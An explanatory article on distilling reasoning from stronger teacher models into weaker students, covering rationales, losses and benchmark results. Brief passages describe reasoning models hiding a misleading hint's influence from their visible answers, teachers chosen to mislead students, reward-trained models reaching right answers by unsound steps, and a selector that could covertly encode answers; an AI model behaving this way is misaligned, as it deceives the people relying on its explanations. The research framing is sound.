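# How a weaker model learns from a stronger model's explanations

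## What does it mean to learn from a stronger model's explanations?

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Large models solve harder problems than small ones, but they are expensive to run. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, needs at least 350 gigabytes of graphics memory. So developers often use a large model to improve a small one. The large model answers questions and writes out reasons for its answers, and the small model either trains on those reasons or takes them as input. The model that supplies the reasons is called the teacher, and the model that uses them is called the student.

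The teacher is normally the stronger model, and strength is usually judged by size. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) treat the model with more parameters as stronger because it does better across a range of tasks. This rule of thumb has exceptions. In *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, then a leading large model, was worse at detecting fake news than BERT, a much smaller model they had trained for the task. Even so, GPT-3.5's written reasons improved BERT's verdicts.

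Hsieh and colleagues use a word problem in which Jesse's room is 11 feet long and 15 feet wide, and she already has 16 square feet of carpet. How much more does she need to cover the floor? The answer is (11 × 15) − 16, or 149 square feet. A teacher model that can solve this problem could give a student model that can't several things to learn from.

### Labels, probabilities and rationales

The simplest signal is a label, in this case 149. A student that trains on labels alone has to work out from many question-and-answer pairs that floor area matters here and that multiplication gives it. It may eventually manage this, but a small model can need a lot of data.

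A full probability distribution carries more. Before a model outputs an answer it assigns a probability to every candidate, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who introduced the term "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the probabilities of the wrong candidates are informative too. An image classifier looking at a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Those ratios describe which things resemble which. The trouble is that the numbers are so close to zero that they barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues soften the distribution with a temperature T:

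$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the model's raw score for candidate i and q_i is the resulting probability. Suppose the teacher's score for 149 is 7 points higher than its score for 165, the answer you get if you forget the carpet Jesse already owns. At the normal temperature of 1, 149 is about 1,100 times as probable as 165. At a temperature of 7 the ratio is only 2.7, so a student trained to match the softened probabilities gets a clear signal that 165 is a near miss.

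Training on a larger model's outputs can greatly improve a smaller one. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also trained to match a larger network's softened probabilities. The larger network made 67. In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's overall bias against that digit, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the larger network's probabilities for images of other digits.

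A language model produces a new distribution over its whole vocabulary at every token, as *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains. But a student's developers can't always access the teacher's distributions. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) assumes that only the teacher's output text is available, so the student has to learn from that text.

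A rationale is text, or a selected part of the input, offered as the reason for an answer. For Jesse's room, the teacher's rationale is that area equals length times width, so the room's area is 11 × 15 square feet. The student gets a general rule and its application, neither of which appears in the answer "149".

That rationale is free text. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, distinguishes free text from highlights, which are words or passages picked out of the input. Structured explanations, such as chains of facts, fall somewhere between. One example in the review pairs the sentence "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" with the claim that the dog is running around his yard. The free-text explanation of the contradiction is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. A highlight could not give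 this explanation, because it can only mark words in the two sentences and neither sentence states that fact. A good highlight is short and sufficient, meaning that the marked words alone are enough to reach the answer. In the carpet problem, it would mark the two lengths and the 16 square feet already owned, but the student would have to learn about the multiplication some other way. Some researchers avoid the word "rationale" for highlights because they think it suggests a human-like intention behind them.

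Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Across the 12 open models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), average trace length ranged from 686 to 5,716 tokens. Developers train these models mainly for correct final answers, so there is no particular reason to expect their traces to be easy for a weaker model to follow. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) stresses that even a correct trace may not suit a given student. Access is also a problem, because the interfaces of proprietary models such as GPT-5 return a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself.

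The order of the text matters for a similar reason. Saha and colleagues contrast a chain of thought, which has the form "Y. So the answer is X", with an explanation after the fact, "The answer is X because Y". Reasons can affect the model's answer only if they come before it, as they do in a chain of thought.

In distillation today, a student trains to reproduce a teacher's outputs, probabilities or internal features. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* formalizes a version in which each training example joins a question to a rationale and an answer, and the student learns to predict that text token by token. The rationale then serves as a sequence of labels, one per token, which makes it easy to combine with the teacher's other signals. For example, *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* examines the setting where a student matches the teacher's probabilities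 at each token of a reasoning trace.

### Three routes into the student

A rationale can serve as a training target. The student receives the carpet question, and training adjusts its parameters until it tends to write the line about area itself. Hsieh and colleagues train the student on two tasks for the same question, producing the answer and producing the rationale. A tag at the front indicates which one the student should output, and training penalizes errors on both. After training, the student no longer needs the teacher. If the next question is about a room of 9 feet by 12, the student works from its own parameters, which should by then encode something about areas.

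Alternatively, the student can read the explanation while it answers, and its parameters need not change. Saha and colleagues placed the teacher's explanation in the student's prompt, next to the question. For GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, the teacher supplied only the first step, because a complete solution contains the answer and the student would only have to copy it. For Jesse's room, the first step would be the area, 11 × 15 square feet, and the student would still have to subtract 16.

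This arrangement requires the teacher to be available for every question, which is why Hsieh and colleagues decided against using rationales as input. Saha and colleagues also tried a variant that needs the teacher less often, in which the student reads explanations of a few other problems as worked examples and then answers new questions without help.

Neither design has a component that assesses the rationale, such as a gate. A gate is a learned weight that sets how much an outside rationale counts relative to the student's own features, which are the lists of numbers a network produces from text. In Hu and colleagues' system, one network converts the news item into features and another converts the teacher's rationale. A further component estimates how useful the rationale is likely to be and scales its contribution to the final verdict.

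Their system only decides between real and fake, so the carpet problem needs a small change to fit it. Suppose the student must choose between 149 and 165. Its own features slightly favor 149, but the teacher's rationale stops at the area of the floor and so favors 165. The student picks 165 if the rationale has a high weight and stays with 149 if the weight is near zero.

The choice of route affects how long a mistake lasts. If the teacher adds 11 and 15 in the question about Jesse's carpet, where it should multiply, a student that reads the line may get that question wrong and the next one right. A student that trains on many such lines keeps the error in its parameters after the teacher is gone. A gate can discount the bad line, though presumably only if its training included similar errors. The routes can also be combined, as when Hu and colleagues distilled their gated system into a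 version that runs without a rationale.

### Which way "weak-to-strong" points

The best-known phrase in this area, "weak-to-strong generalization", refers to the opposite arrangement, in which a strong model trains on labels from a weak one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this arrangement in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as an analogy for a future in which humans have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The strong models regularly outperformed their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues noted that most earlier work on teachers and students, including distillation, had not looked at students much more capable than their teachers.

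Burns and colleagues argue that a strong student learning from a weak teacher already has the relevant ability from its earlier training, and that the weak labels only have to bring it out. A weak student may lack that ability, in which case a stronger teacher's explanation has to supply something new, or at least something the student could not easily have got from labels.

The term "weak-to-strong" describes which model teaches which, and either the weaker or the stronger model can teach through explanations. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained strong students on the reasoning traces of weak teachers. One teacher with 1.5 billion parameters solved 59% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and a student with 7 billion solved 60.2% before training. After training on the teacher's traces that ended in correct answers,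 the student solved 79%. It reached 80.2% through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts and needs more compute.

"Weak-to-strong" usually describes a weaker model teaching a stronger one. Roytburg and colleagues, however, use "weak-to-strong legibility" for how easily weaker models can use a stronger model's trace. Here the stronger model teaches the weaker one, so "strong-to-weak" is the clearer name. It helps to check in each paper which model wrote the text and which one used it.

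### Four ways a source can fail

A student may use a rationale exactly as intended and still do worse because the rationale was bad. The simplest flaw is a wrong answer. For example, the teacher might leave out the carpet Jesse already has and answer 165, or add the sides of the room instead of multiplying them and answer 10. Anyone with an answer key can catch these errors and drop the examples from the training data. But when a student gets a rationale for a live question, there is usually no key to check it against.

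An answer key also can't catch a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. To compute 11 × 15 − 16, a teacher might write 11 × 15 = 155 and then 155 − 16 = 149. Both lines are false, but the errors cancel and 149 is correct. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) therefore separates final-answer error from trace error, which counts mistakes in the steps. Feedback on answers alone reduced wrong answers with little labeling, but reducing bad steps required feedback on the steps themselves or an approximation of it.

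*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) catalogues solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, produced by a small model trained with rewards only for correct answers. Sometimes the model tests a formula on three numbers and concludes that it holds for all numbers. Sometimes it divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, or assumes that a triangle is equilateral and happens to be right. It may get x = −5 instead of 5 when the question only asks for the absolute value. It may cancel the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

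In what Mang and colleagues call a miracle step, the model writes several confused lines and then the correct result, with no derivation. They suspect that memory explains much of this last type. When they made the model answer with no reasoning at all, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63% for the other types. Larger models had the same fault. It appeared in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, on a set of 32 problems that the small model had only ever solved by unsound reasoning. These are 2025 models, and the problems were chosen to provoke the error, so the rates don't show how often it occurs on ordinary problems.

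A rationale can also be sound without reflecting how the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it is to people) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). Suppose Jesse's problem was in the teacher's training data, and the teacher produces 149 from memory and attaches a correct derivation. The derivation is just as useful to a student that needs to learn about areas, because it is still correct.

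An explanation does harm when it hides a cause of the answer that the student should discount. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer of an open-weight reasoning model. The model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning trace but not in its visible answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. A student that saw only the visible answers would not see the hint acknowledged in about two thirds of the cases.

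Finally, a teacher is misleading if a person or a training process has written or chosen its explanations to make the student answer wrongly, and choosing alone can be enough. In one experiment, Saha and colleagues had the teacher start with the questions where it predicted its explanations would help least. By the time it had explained 60% of the questions, the student's accuracy had fallen to chance.

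A misleading rationale may match an honest mistake word for word. The difference is in which questions the teacher gets wrong. A fallible teacher, built to be right but sometimes wrong, makes errors wherever it happens to be weak, while a misleading teacher's errors can be concentrated on the questions where this particular student is most likely to accept them. Coping well with a fallible teacher is therefore little evidence that a student could withstand a misleading one.

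## How is a student trained on a teacher's rationales, and what does it gain?

Most distillation assumes that the teacher can make mistakes but isn't misleading. The teacher solves problems that come with an answer key, developers discard solutions with wrong final answers, and the student trains on the rest. This is off-policy distillation because the teacher writes all the training text.

### Building the training set

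Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, describe a simple version of the procedure. They take a dataset of questions with known answers and add "Let's think step by step" to each question. The teacher, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, writes a rationale, and they then prompt it again for a final answer. If this answer matches the known one, the question, rationale and answer together become one training example. Otherwise, they discard the example. For Jesse's carpet, this filter removes a rationale that ends in 165 but keeps one that ends in 149, even if its steps are faulty.

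One question can supply many training examples. A language model picks each token partly at random, so asking it the same question again usually produces a different rationale. One solution might multiply 11 by 15 directly, while another counts 11 rows of 15 square feet. Ho and colleagues collected up to 64 rationales per question this way.

The filter also discards data, presumably most of it from the hardest problems. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022), Magister, Mallinson and colleagues kept more of it by showing the teacher the correct answer before it wrote its rationale. On the training problems of GSM8K, their teacher, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, got 60% right without the answer and 79% with it. In a sample of the rationales that had changed, they found that most of the benefit came from PaLM repairing a missing or wrong step, rather than repeating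 the same bad reasoning and putting the right number at the end. The method produced usable rationales for 5,337 of 6,725 problems.

### The loss

The student is a model that has already learned to predict text, and it now gets further training, or fine-tuning, on the teacher's solutions. Write x for a question and y for the teacher's text, meaning the rationale followed by the answer. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

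$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

where N is the number of examples, T_i is the number of tokens in the i-th text, and π_θ is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, gives to the next token after seeing the question and all of the teacher's earlier tokens.

Suppose the teacher has written "The area is 11" and the next token is "×". A student that gives "×" a probability of 0.05, because it expects a plus sign, has a loss of about 3.0 on that token. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. Training does this for every token of every rationale, and words like "the" and "is" count as much as the multiplication sign.

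This loss needs nothing from the teacher except text. It is still related to the matching of probabilities that Hinton and colleagues proposed. Write q for the teacher's distribution over whole solutions to a question. Averaged over many solutions drawn from q, the student's loss on that question is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)$$

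Here H(q) is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student can't change. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. Minimizing the loss on enough samples therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's whole distribution. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the same decomposition for single tokens.

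Training on one rationale per question gives the student a single sample from the teacher's distribution q, and more samples represent q better. If the rationales are filtered to keep only those with correct answers, the student moves towards q restricted to those solutions, which is a somewhat better teacher than q itself.

Under the formula, the student always continues from the teacher's earlier tokens during training, but when it answers a question it continues from its own, including any mistakes. This is a weakness, and training on the student's own text is meant to address it.

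### What the first students gained

Magister and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an open Google model, in several sizes. The largest, with 11 billion parameters, solved 8.1% of the GSM8K test problems after training on answers alone and 22.0% after training on PaLM's rationales. PaLM itself solved 56.9%. The student reached 18.4% with rationales from GPT-3 and 19.9% with the solutions that come with the dataset, so on this task it did slightly better with PaLM's rationales than with the dataset's own solutions.

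Arithmetic errors accounted for much of the remaining gap between student and teacher. When Magister and colleagues used a calculator to correct the student's arithmetic, its score rose from 22.0% to 38.2%. The same correction raised the score of PaLM, the teacher, by less than two points. The student had apparently learned to set up many problems that it then computed wrongly.

The gains did not extend to every task. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that depend on scattered facts. Magister and colleagues write that rationales raised the student's score on it from 68.1% to 72.0%, but their table shows that this result came from the rationales supplied with the dataset. The student scored 67.2% with PaLM's rationales and 63.8% with GPT-3's, both below the score of the student trained on answers alone. Magister and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the facts the questions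 call for. A rationale can show the student how to combine facts, but it supplies only the facts it mentions.

Ho and colleagues found a similar split across 12 tasks. Their students were smaller versions of GPT-3, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters. The table gives the largest student's accuracy in percent on seven of the tasks. "Several rationales" means 64 per question for MultiArith and SVAMP and 8 for the others. A dash marks a combination they did not run because of its cost.

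| Task | Answers only | One rationale | Several rationales | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 15.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 78.9 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 20.7 | 12.7 | 30.3 | 64.7 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 6.1 | 6.8 | – | 40.3 |
| Date Understanding | 14.4 | 60.4 | 83.8 | 73.9 |
| Coin Flip (tracking heads and tails) | 72.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
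| StrategyQA | 65.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 53.6 |
| CommonSenseQA | 76.2 | 56.8 | – | 61.8 |

With one rationale per question, the student beat its counterpart trained only on answers on 7 of the 12 tasks and lost on the other 5. Using several rationales per question turned the loss on SVAMP into a clear win, which is consistent with the argument about draws from q, but the student still lost on StrategyQA. On StrategyQA and CommonSenseQA, a small student trained on human answers already did better than the teacher, so the teacher may not have had much to teach.

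The student outperformed its teacher on date and coin-flip tasks. These tasks have a narrow, repetitive form, and fine-tuning fits the student to that form, while the teacher answers from a general prompt. Ho and colleagues noticed that many test questions in such datasets share a template with training questions. When they split the data so that no template appeared in both sets, the students still showed meaningful reasoning, though this is little evidence of how they would do on less regular problems.

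Even on coin-flip problems, it is unclear how well the learned procedure extends to longer sequences. Magister and colleagues trained T5 on sequences of two flips, with rationales filled in from a template, and tested it on longer ones. On three flips it scored 86.7%, while a student trained only on answers scored 13.1%. On four flips it scored 70.5%, slightly below the answers-only student's 73.8%.

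### Answering without writing the rationale

The students described so far must write out a rationale before every answer, because they learned to predict the answer from the question and the rationale together. Without the rationale, they are in a situation they have not trained for. Writing the rationale makes each answer slower, and every step is another chance to make a mistake.

The two-task training of Hsieh and colleagues avoids this. Its loss is

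$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

The label loss is the cross-entropy on the answer, and the rationale loss is the cross-entropy on the rationale, each given only the question. The weight λ sets how much the rationale loss counts. Because the student learns to predict the answer from the question alone, after training it can answer without first generating a rationale. Training on the rationales still affects its answers because both tasks update the same parameters.

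"Distilling Step-by-Step" compares two ways of training a student on rationales: joining the rationale and label in one text, or treating them as two separate tasks. It tests both on four datasets, using a T5 student with 220 million parameters and PaLM as the teacher. On ANLI, a deliberately hard test of judging whether one text supports or contradicts another, the student scored 43.6% after training on labels alone, 43.5% with the joined format, and 49.6% with two tasks. On CommonSenseQA, the scores were 62.2%, 61.4% and 63.3%. For a very small student, the joined format could be worse than using no rationales, while two tasks helped on all four datasets, though sometimes by only about a point.

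The savings in data were larger than the gains in accuracy. On e-SNLI, an easier dataset of the same type as ANLI, the student trained on rationales needed only 12.5% of the training examples to beat a student trained on every label. It needed 25% on ANLI, 75% on CommonSenseQA and 80% on SVAMP.

Hsieh and colleagues' best-known result is that a T5 with 770 million parameters beat PaLM on ANLI after training on 80% of the data. This is a real saving for a developer who needs only that task. It doesn't make the student the stronger model in general, since the student had trained on thousands of examples for this task and PaLM had only a handful in its prompt.

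In another experiment, the student had no answer key and trained on all of PaLM's labels, right or wrong, because there was no way to filter them. A student with 11 billion parameters still beat PaLM on three of the four datasets. It fell short on SVAMP, which has only 800 examples, but caught up after training on additional unlabeled problems. Rationales from a teacher with 20 billion parameters also helped on every dataset, but less than PaLM's did.

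### Long traces from reasoning models

The rationales of 2022 were a few sentences long. In January 2025 DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model. Its traces run to thousands of tokens, in which it checks its work, reconsiders earlier steps and tries alternative approaches. DeepSeek-AI used that model as a teacher for much smaller ones. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the students included versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion. The Qwen students trained on about 800,000 samples, roughly 150 times as many as Magister and colleagues had for GSM8K. The training was ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

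The teacher had acquired its reasoning in a different way. DeepSeek-AI first trained a large model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program rewarded those with the right final answer and the required format. Each solution then received a score relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

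Here r_i is the reward of solution i, and G is the number of solutions, which is 16. Training makes solutions with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. The model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers therefore added some fine-tuning on readable examples and further rounds of training.

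On all of the benchmarks in DeepSeek-AI's comparison, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that had learned from R1's traces beat a Qwen model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone. The formula suggests why. If only correct answers are rewarded and one of the 16 solutions is right, that solution scores about 3.9 and the wrong ones about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the success. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. This happens much more often to a weak model than to a strong one. Distillation gives the weak model a complete solution even when all its own attempts would fail.

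*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) measures coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning made small models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, but it did not extend their coverage beyond that of the original model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on R1's traces did exceed the coverage of the model it started from. This fits the idea that a teacher's rationales can teach a student something new, while rewards can only select among things it already does. However, this evidence comes from a single distilled student. It also shouldn't be read as a limit on reinforcement learning in general, since the abilities that R1 passed on came largely from reinforcement learning in a bigger model.

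A student that writes out its reasoning uses extra computation each time it answers. Hsieh and colleagues' student avoids this by answering without a rationale, but it then can't work through a problem in writing first. For competition mathematics, the saved computation doesn't seem worth that loss.

Developers still train students on teacher-written traces in 2026, but increasingly combine them with other signals. Song and Zheng describe methods that train on a mixture of teacher and student responses, or have the student continue a solution the teacher has started. Their survey covers on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores what the student writes, and discusses models including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2, which combines reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation in several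 subject areas, and instructions for on-policy distillation in verl, a widely used training library. Off-policy training on teacher-written traces remains the simplest option, and the only one of these that works from a fixed file of text.

### Measuring an explanation by what it teaches

A gain in accuracy shows that a set of rationales helped, but it is also possible to turn this around and use the student as a measuring instrument. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose that an explanation of a model's behavior is good to the extent that it helps a student predict that model. They train one student on the teacher's inputs and outputs and another on the same data with explanations attached. Then they test both on new inputs with no explanations, and measure how often each student f_S agrees with the teacher f_T:

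$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the student and teacher agree on input x and 0 when they don't, so A is their rate of agreement. The value of the explanations is the difference in A between the two students. Because the target is the teacher's answer, right or wrong, a student that corrected the teacher's errors would score lower.

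Withholding explanations at test time prevents a student from scoring well just by reading the teacher's answer off the explanation. For example, a teacher that classifies film reviews could highlight the first tenth of the words in every review it judges positive and the second tenth in every review it judges negative. A student shown these highlights during the test could match every verdict from their position alone, but they wouldn't help it classify reviews without them. Pruthi and colleagues tested this scheme with a BERT student and 1,000 training reviews. The student agreed with the teacher 91.5% of the time when trained without explanations, but only 82.8% when trained with the highlights.

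Training a student on highlights requires changing its loss. Pruthi and colleagues mainly used a penalty that pushes the student's attention (the weights it uses to combine information from different words) towards the highlighted words. They also tried a two-task setup like Hsieh and colleagues', in which the student learns to predict the highlights as well as the verdict.

Attribution methods score how much each input word contributed to the teacher's output. In a comparison of seven such methods, highlights taken from the teacher's own attention helped the student most, raising agreement from 91.5% to 93.9% in the same setting. With LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around each example, agreement was 91.3%. The ranking was broadly similar across students.

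The gains shrink as the student gets more training examples. Highlights by human readers improved a student's accuracy by 6 points with 600 reviews and by 2.9 points with 1,200. In question answering, a teacher model's explanations added 7.9 points with 250 examples and nothing with 16,000. As in Hsieh and colleagues' work, explanations mostly reduce the number of examples the student needs.

One weakness of the test is that even random highlights can help the student. With one small recurrent network as the student and 4,000 reviews, agreement was 71.1% without explanations, 75.8% with random highlights and 77.4% with the trivial ones. Some of the benefit must have come from the extra training task rather than the content of the highlights, although the difference nearly vanished with 8,000 reviews. Any such experiment therefore needs random highlights as a control. The results also may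 not apply to people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that when Pruthi and colleagues ran a small study with human students, the results differed significantly from the automated ones.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applied the test to language models that answer questions about a Wikipedia passage. The student was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and the teachers were models with 7 or 8 billion. Two versions of the student had to write an answer and an explanation in the same format, but only one was penalized for errors in the explanation. Comparing them isolates the effect of learning the explanation's text. Both then answered a new question about a passage, and Hong and Roth checked how often each version gave exactly the teacher's answer.

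With Llama-3 as the teacher, step-by-step rationales helped the student most, adding 15.3 points. With Mistral as the teacher, they added only 3.3 points, slightly less than the 4.3 points from explanations written after the answer. Explanations that named the sentence or word with the highest attribution score made almost no difference, with effects ranging from a loss of one point to a gain of 0.2.

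The same sentences looked valuable in a different test, in which Hong and Roth gave explanations to a judge, GPT-5-mini, as it predicted a teacher's answer to a second question. The most influential sentence improved the predictions by 10 to 17 points, and step-by-step rationales improved them by 18 to 24. Part of the difference between the two tests may be an artifact. The student had the passage, but the prompts that Hong and Roth print show the judge the questions and the teacher's earlier answer without the passage, so any sentence quoted from it gave the judge new information. Even randomly chosen sentences helped by about 4.5 points. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that an explanation that helps a reader will also work as training data.

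### Learning which parts of the input matter

In those experiments, the highlights were taken from a model that had already been trained. Other systems have highlighting built in. One network, the generator, selects a small part of the input, and a second, the predictor, receives only that part and gives the answer. The selection is a rationale in a strict sense because nothing else can have influenced the predictor.

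Such systems are hard to train because the generator uses the predictor's success to learn what to select, but the predictor can't succeed until the generator selects something useful. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, show that this problem affects small networks most. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and let the predictor see about 15% of each picture. The largest network lost 2 points of accuracy compared with seeing the full picture, and the smallest lost 17.

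Their method, REKD, gives the small system a large one as a teacher. The student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}} + (1-\alpha)\left[\lambda_R\sum_{l} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(S^{T}_{l}\,\|\,S^{S}_{l}\right) + \tau^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\hat{Y}^{T}\,\|\,\hat{Y}^{S}\right)\right]$$

The superscripts T and S stand for teacher and student. The first term is the student's ordinary training objective, which rewards correct answers and keeps the selection near its target size. In the brackets, S_l contains the probabilities of selecting or skipping part l of the input. By matching the teacher's probabilities, the student learns which words or image patches the teacher would pick. Ŷ contains the probabilities of the possible answers, as in Hinton and colleagues' distillation. The weights α and λ_R were 0.3 and 0.5. The temperature τ fell from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the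 student first matched soft preferences among the parts and later had to match firm choices.

Dai and Goebel tested two students on each of three datasets. For CIFAR-100, they used the dataset's 20 broad categories. For the IMDB film reviews, the predictor received about 10% of the words.

| Dataset | Student | Without teacher | With teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 88.9% | 96.8% |
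| CIFAR-10 | Tiny | 79.7% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small | 77.9% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny | 64.5% | 77.7% |
| IMDB | Small | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| IMDB | Mini | 86.3% | 89.2% |

On both image datasets, the small student nearly matched its teacher. Dai and Goebel also tested the teacher's choice of patches and its answers separately. On CIFAR-10, distilling only the choice of patches brought the small student to 96.7%, almost the full effect. Distilling only the answers brought it to 70.2%, far worse than having no teacher, perhaps because the student had to reproduce the teacher's answers while looking at different patches. A student that learned from another system of its own size reached 91.1%, so steadier training explains some of the gain, but most of it came from the stronger teacher's choice of patches.

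The IMDB students scored 1.5 to 1.7 points higher than networks of the same size that read whole reviews, but those networks were trained without a teacher, so the comparison doesn't show that reading less is better.

REKD is open to a version of the cheating that Pruthi and colleagues designed their test to exclude. The selection is present at test time, so a generator could in principle signal the answer through which patches it picks, instead of picking patches that show the object. High accuracy can't rule this out. Dai and Goebel acknowledge the risk and argue that matching the teacher's selections leaves the student less freedom to develop such a code. This protects the student only if the teacher doesn't already use such a code, so they recommend validating the teacher's selections before training a student on them.

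## Why can a stronger teacher be harder to learn from?

Small students often learn less from the longest and most sophisticated solutions, even when they all end in the right answer. A model that solves more problems can still be the better teacher, since its rationales may give the student something it lacks. In Hsieh and colleagues' comparison, PaLM's rationales helped students more than those of a model with 20 billion parameters.

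### Long traces and small students

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. They also compared two ordinary teachers, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. Each comparison used only problems that both teachers had solved. The table shows each student's average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

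| Student | Short traces | Long traces | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Llama 8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
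| Qwen 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama 70B | 54.3 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 57.6 |

Every student with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and every larger one did better with long traces. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. They also apply the term to teacher size, but the evidence for that is weaker because only the three smallest students did worse with the 72-billion-parameter teacher, one of them by less than a point. AIME 2024, one of the five benchmarks, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises a student's average by about 0.7 points.

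Small students seem to have trouble finishing their answers. After training on long traces, a 3-billion-parameter student wrote an average of 3,385 tokens per answer, compared with 576 after training on short ones. Li, Yue and colleagues print an example in which it repeats the same thoughts and never stops. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The team made a series of teachers by blending the weights of a reasoning model and a model that gives short answers in different proportions. As the teachers' solutions became shorter, the students' accuracy rose, mostly because the students finished more answers before the length limit.

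Kim and colleagues also found that in 41 of 54 combinations of teacher and student, the student scored lower after training than before. These students were instruction-tuned models that could already solve some of the problems. Comparing two teachers without the student's original score as a baseline can't show whether both made the student worse.

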